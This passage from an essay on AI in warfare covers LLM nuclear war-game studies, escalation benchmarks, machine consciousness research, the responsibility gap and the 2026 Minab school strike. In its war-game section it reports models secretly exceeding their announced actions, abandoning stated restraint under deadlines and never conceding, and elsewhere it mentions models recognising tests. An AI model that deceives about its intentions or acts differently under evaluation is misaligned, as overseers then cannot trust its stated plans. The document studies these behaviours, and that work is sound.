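Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested conduct under a different kind of pressure, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. There were 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

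Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached or passed each of three levels. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, and strategic ones against the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
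| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one.

The models mostly cited reputation and advantage as their reasons. Claude, playing against itself, explained a large nuclear escalation by saying that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Gemini described its unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". Claude was also selectively honest. At low levels of violence it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

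GPT-5.2 comes closest to showing the gap that AISI found. In one game it wrote that it would not "initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available". It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. It could have argued that its conventional responses had run out. It still used the language of the laws of war, describing its final strike in one game as "strictly limited to military targets". The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not be the only cause of the change, but a general who had seen only the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how the model would act in the others.

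These results are weaker evidence about the models' values than they appear. Payne gave the leaders personalities, including one who liked risk, and every game had a winner. A peaceful person may willingly destroy cities in a board game. Wiener's worry about how a war game is scored also applies here. The games are better evidence about the advice an army might get if it described a real crisis to a model as a contest.

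Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler method and found much less support for nuclear weapons. They gave eight models single multiple-choice questions about crises, naming real countries, and collected about 380,000 answers on escalation and other nuclear policy. On the escalation questions, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

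The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and on escalation all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. A model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every question would match about as often (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). An officer who asked such a model once would get some other answer about one time in seven. Researchers have to establish that a model has a consistent answer before asking whether it acts on its values.

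On the 1943 view, the games show two systems that respond to each other's moves and keep adjusting their actions in order to win. These adjustments often made matters worse. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its violence only 25 per cent of the time. A follower of Jonas would point out that neither leader had a country or a body to lose. Payne argued in 2021 that machines lack the bodily and emotional basis of human judgement about war, for better and for worse. Yet Claude had nothing to fear and still stopped short of strategic war in every game. Restraint can evidently come from something other than fear, though nobody knows how reliable that restraint is.

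### Whether any of these systems has experiences

A model that acted on its stated values in every test might still feel nothing. Researchers have tried several ways to find out whether models feel anything, and they disagree about what any of these methods can show.

In 2023 a group of 19 researchers led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long drew up a list of 14 features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. One theory, for example, requires a workspace of limited capacity whose contents are available to every other part of the system. The group concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the listed features. Their method assumes that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Someone who rejects that assumption could agree that a system has all 14 features and still see no reason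 to think it conscious.

Other researchers borrow tests from animal research. Hermit crabs given small electric shocks are quicker to leave a poor shell than a good one, which suggests that they weigh something like pain against the value of the shell. In 2024, researchers from Google and the London School of Economics told language models that the highest-scoring option in a game would cause them pain. Some models gave up points once the described pain became severe enough.

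The same pattern is much weaker evidence of feeling in a model than in a crab, because the model has learned from millions of descriptions of how people avoid pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem, because a system trained on human writing can reproduce the usual signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything. The problem also affects denials, since developers can train a model to say it has no feelings.

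Looking inside the network avoids some of this difficulty. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of activity for a particular concept in Claude, added that pattern while the model was running, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best versions of Claude identified the added concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey knew which concept he had added, so he could check the answer, which nobody can do with a model's report of sadness. But a system can detect one of its own states without feeling it, as a car does when its oil is low.

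The 1943 paper offers little help here because it began by ignoring what happens inside the object. By its definition, a model that gives up points to avoid described pain has a purpose, whether or not anything hurts. Jonas's followers would deny that the model feels pain without needing a test, because a language model does not have to keep itself alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth reaches a similar view from research on how brains regulate bodies, and thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Every being that people agree is conscious is alive, but this does not show which features of living things matter, since every chess player was also alive until engineers built a machine that could play.

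### What would settle these questions

To show that a model acts on its stated values, researchers would have to change the values and see the conduct change. They could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, and also train one of them to judge that deceiving outsiders is wrong. If that copy deceived fewer people in situations unlike any in its training, including under deadlines and after prolonged failure, the judgement would be affecting its conduct. The AISI replays came close to such a test. The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about harm but not its attack rate, which is direct evidence that its judgement was not controlling its conduct in that setting.

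The models would also have to be unable to tell the test from real work, which is becoming hard to arrange. It also matters if a model mistakes real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that signs of simulation awareness appeared in 0.76 per cent of traffic from real use inside the company. An armed system fully committed to sparing civilians might still kill them if it took a real town for an exercise.

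An agreed test for experience is further away. Doctors can check their methods for detecting consciousness against what patients later say they felt during an operation, but a language model's reports of experience are themselves in doubt. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed keeping a machine away from all human talk about minds and seeing whether it arrives at such ideas by itself. No commercial language model could take that test, because its makers have already trained it on human writing about minds. A follower of Jonas would not accept a pass as evidence of experience in something that was never alive.

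An army that wants to know only whether a weapon will spare civilians does not need to test whether the weapon is conscious. Purves and colleagues may need such a test if a machine must be conscious to act for moral reasons.

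## Who is responsible when a machine kills, and whom people blame

A court might also need such a test. If an autonomous weapon killed prisoners, somebody could propose putting it on trial. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks a trial would make sense only if the weapon could suffer.

Sparrow (2010) recalled that he came to the subject while writing about robot pets such as Sony's Aibo, when he noticed how much robotics research the military was funding. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) calls Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) the classic statement of the responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had used that phrase in 2004 for cases where a learning machine does harm and no one can fairly be blamed.

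### Programmer, commander or machine

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has gone wrong with its sensors or its orders. It attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

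Sparrow's main premise is that somebody must be answerable for every death in a just war. An army that kills people when nobody is answerable treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He then considers who could answer for the bombed column.

If the programmers warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also do things its programmers neither chose nor predicted. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

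Armies would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when a shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair for the weapons of 2007. But people want smarter weapons because such weapons choose their own targets, so the officer's orders influence what happens but don't determine it. Punishing the officer becomes less fair as the machine decides more.

The last candidate is the machine itself, which people could lock up, shock through its damage sensors or destroy. Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to keep people from being killed. Since he finds that none of the three candidates can be held responsible, he concludes that using such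 weapons would be unethical.

His reason for ruling out the machine is open to question. Punishing a murderer who felt no pain or remorse and didn't mind prison might be pointless, but few people would call him innocent. So even if a machine cannot suffer, it might still be responsible. Companies fined by courts are a poor counterexample, because their owners lose money and their managers may have to explain themselves.

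In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley answers Sparrow differently, arguing that engineers should want military robots to respond to criticism and blame. Punishment would then work as a kind of feedback, like the guilt counter that switches off the weapons of Arkin's robot. This might make the robot safer, but the widow of a prisoner it had killed would probably not feel that anybody had answered for his death.

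### What a commander accepts

Many of Sparrow's critics think he is too quick to excuse the officer. Suppose tests show that a weapon picks a wrong target once in fifty attacks. An officer who orders 500 attacks should expect about ten wrong ones. She doesn't choose which ones, but she has accepted that they will happen, so the victims' families can ask her to answer for them.

Sparrow could answer that his aircraft did not make a mistake of this kind, and that nobody had measured how often it would murder prisoners. But if it murders prisoners often, its users will soon know, and launching it is reckless. If it does so too rarely for careful testing to give any hint, the case is more like that of a reliable soldier who suddenly goes mad. Sparrow accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and it is hard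 to see how the users of such a weapon could fail to know how it behaves.

This reply closes most of the gap, but a difference in the degree of blame remains. The officer was reckless, but if the aircraft really meant to kill the prisoners, they were murdered, and nobody is guilty of murder. Whether this is a problem depends on what the aircraft is. A follower of Jonas would say it had no purposes, so the launch was reckless but there was no murderer. If the aircraft were a person, a court could try it for murder. The problem arises only for a machine between the two, which has reasons of its own but doesn't fully understand what it does.

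Sparrow accepts this, and compares such machines with child soldiers, who can make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to bear the blame for them. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting, without needing to decide who was to blame for each person the children shot. Governments could likewise make it a crime to launch a weapon that nobody can control, whether or not the weapon has any inner life. This would remove much of the gap in responsibility and create the ban Sparrow wanted.

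Others would divide the responsibility. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that soldiers already act within limits that their superiors set, and that the people who set a robot's limits, including developers and civilian leaders as well as the officer in the field, should answer for what it does within them. This seems fair, but it can leave each person with very little responsibility. If thirty people each made a small, understandable mistake, a court may find that none of them did enough to deserve prison.

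Killings by human soldiers can also go unpunished. The US Army charged 26 men over the My Lai massacre but convicted only one, Lieutenant William Calley. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges. Sparrow can fairly say that people could have been punished in these cases, whereas his aircraft leaves nobody to prosecute for murder, though that difference might not matter much to a victim's family.

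### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to prevent the gap by insisting on meaningful human control, which means that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for its use of force. Almost everyone in the debate supports this idea, partly because it is so vague. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

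Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, give one of the more exact definitions of meaningful human control in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. People must make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as life, safety and privacy, though machines may carry them out. A guided torpedo meets this definition because people decide what it should hit before it leaves the ship. The case is less clear for a mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, and less clear still for an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The researchers admit that there is no sharp boundary and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

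They also say that control means little unless the person has enough time and information. Their example is a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation on a motorway. The driver is legally in charge for a second or two and then becomes the scapegoat for a bad design.

Officers tend to know more about a situation when they have less time to think about it. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe Taliban fighters shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small block of flats that may have families inside. An officer planning a week earlier can think carefully about when to call in an air strike but cannot know who will be in the flats, while an officer under fire knows more about the building but has no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving room for last-minute changes,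 which is sensible but only reduces the problem.

Armies also want autonomy most where human control is hardest to keep, such as when there are too many machines for people to watch. If one operator supervises 40 drones and each needs two decisions an hour, the operator has at most 45 seconds for each decision. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that armies would promise human oversight and later drop it for fear of losing to an enemy that operated without it.

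He also saw that keeping a person in charge might not be enough. He described a fighter pilot whose computer sorts radar signals into friends and enemies and displays them as icons. The pilot decides to fire, but relies on the icons. If the computer has labelled an airliner as an enemy, is the pilot responsible for shooting it down? Van Diggelen and colleagues would forbid any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, that would rule out the pilot's display and most of the software that armies now use to find targets.

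### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* describes an Associated Press investigation that found at least one American missile had hit the school. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children. Experts working for the UN Human Rights Council put the number at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

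American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers find and manage targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 in the first month. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school. People send a Tomahawk to a chosen location, so it is not an autonomous weapon as most people define one, and the attack was closer to the case of Sparrow's fighter pilot.

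Nobody outside the American government has seen the full evidence about what went wrong, but officials have talked to the press. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), summarising American reports, says that American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that had no link to the main military intelligence database. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, also says that the record was not updated to reflect the change in the site.

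Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir says it never agreed to make. A patient can die in the same way when a doctor and a pharmacist each assume the other has asked about allergies. People would want to know what each had been told to do, and they would not need to decide whether the pharmacy's computer had a conscience to find out.

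Maven's role is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that it recommended the school site as a target. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was giving his opinion, not the findings of an inquiry. Both accounts could easily be right, in which case the important question is what that person knew when approving the strike.

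By the end of November, the American government had published no findings. In March, the press reported that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed a "targeting error" (quoted in Turse, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). The military began a fuller investigation that month and interviewed service members. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, leaks described a finished but unreleased review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the review reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said in October that the public would have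 to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

The UN experts did publish their report, in September. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray missile meant for the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The passages quoted by Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describe a failure to check what the building was that went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. Anzalone also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, which could mislead a reader into thinking that somebody had set out to kill children. The report has no binding legal force. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and the White House said that only Iran had committed war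 crimes.

The experts could find recklessness without deciding anything about Maven's mind, because recklessness is a fault in people. The leaks also suggest many people to question, including whoever kept the 2019 warning in a separate system, whoever cut the staff and whoever approved the target. Minab is therefore weak evidence that such deaths leave nobody to blame, and much better evidence that responsibility is hard to divide among many people. As far as anyone knows, no machine made the final decision, but the relatives are still waiting for the explanation Sparrow thought they were owed, of who decided and why.

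It is harder to say whether anyone had meaningful control over the strike. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this does not tell us how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams were presumably working at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. More time would not have connected the two databases, but an analyst with an hour to spare could have looked at the commercial pictures and seen the football pitch. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is only a partial excuse, since people chose the pace. Wiener thought that officials would use machines to avoid responsibility, and he would have wanted to know who made that choice.

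### Whom people blame

IBTimes UK ran a headline saying that the Pentagon "Blames AI System", although the causes listed under it included old intelligence and missing staff. Such headlines are easy to write because people are willing to blame machines to some extent, and psychologists have tried to find out how far that willingness goes.

In a study published in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot. The answers varied along two main dimensions: the ability to feel things such as pain and hunger, and the ability to plan and exercise self-control. People thought the robot had some ability to plan and almost no ability to feel. They linked deserving punishment mostly with planning and self-control, and deserving protection from harm mostly with feeling. If most people think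 this way, they do not share Sparrow's view that whatever cannot suffer cannot deserve punishment.

For *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran nine experiments on whether people want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Most people preferred a human to decide, even when they learned that the machine's decision had turned out well. People who thought machines less able to think and feel objected more. Limiting the machine to giving advice, or describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but it was hard to remove.

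The link with perceived mind may run partly the other way, since people who dislike the idea of a robot judge may also rate its ability to think lower. The experiment that described a machine as more capable of feeling is better evidence, because the researchers changed the description and measured the effect on people's answers. Experiments like these can show which mental capacities people attribute to machines, but not whether machines have them.

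Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how much people blame a person, a company or a robot for the same act. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept the 513 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain washed the danger away. About 43 people read each version and rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7.

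Blame depended far more on Jarvis's knowledge than on the type of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for about 4 per cent. The type of agent made no significant overall difference to how wrong the act seemed. Participants were also about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the employee did. Stuart and Kneer let participants say more cautiously that the robot "had information", but participants didn't prefer that wording.

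When people fell ill, readers blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than when nobody was hurt, which is the reverse of how people usually judge each other. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real victims make people look for a human who is really responsible. They also warn that a robot trained on people's blame would be criticized less when it did more harm, and so might learn to make dangerous choices.

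That pattern may not hold up. With about 43 readers per version, the drop in blame was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't know. Other researchers have found that people blame robots more than humans for certain costly decisions. Reactions to a story about fertiliser may also poorly predict how people would react to a dead child. Stuart and Kneer say that people's willingness to blame robots does not establish whether robots deserve it, though they think blaming robots could gain legal weight if it became common.

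Surveys find broad opposition to autonomous weapons, but not always because of concerns about blame. In a 28-country poll that Ipsos conducted for campaigners at the end of 2020, just over 60 per cent of people opposed the weapons and about a fifth supported them. About two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said that the weapons would be unaccountable. In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use such weapons when told that this would protect American troops.

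In 2024 Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka published an experiment that separated three common worries, about accidents, responsibility and human dignity. Americans' views of autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether they believed the weapons made more mistakes than those under human control. There was only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more opposed. Many Americans might therefore accept a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, which is what Arkin hopes to build. Sparrow would still ask who is responsible for the mistakes it did make.
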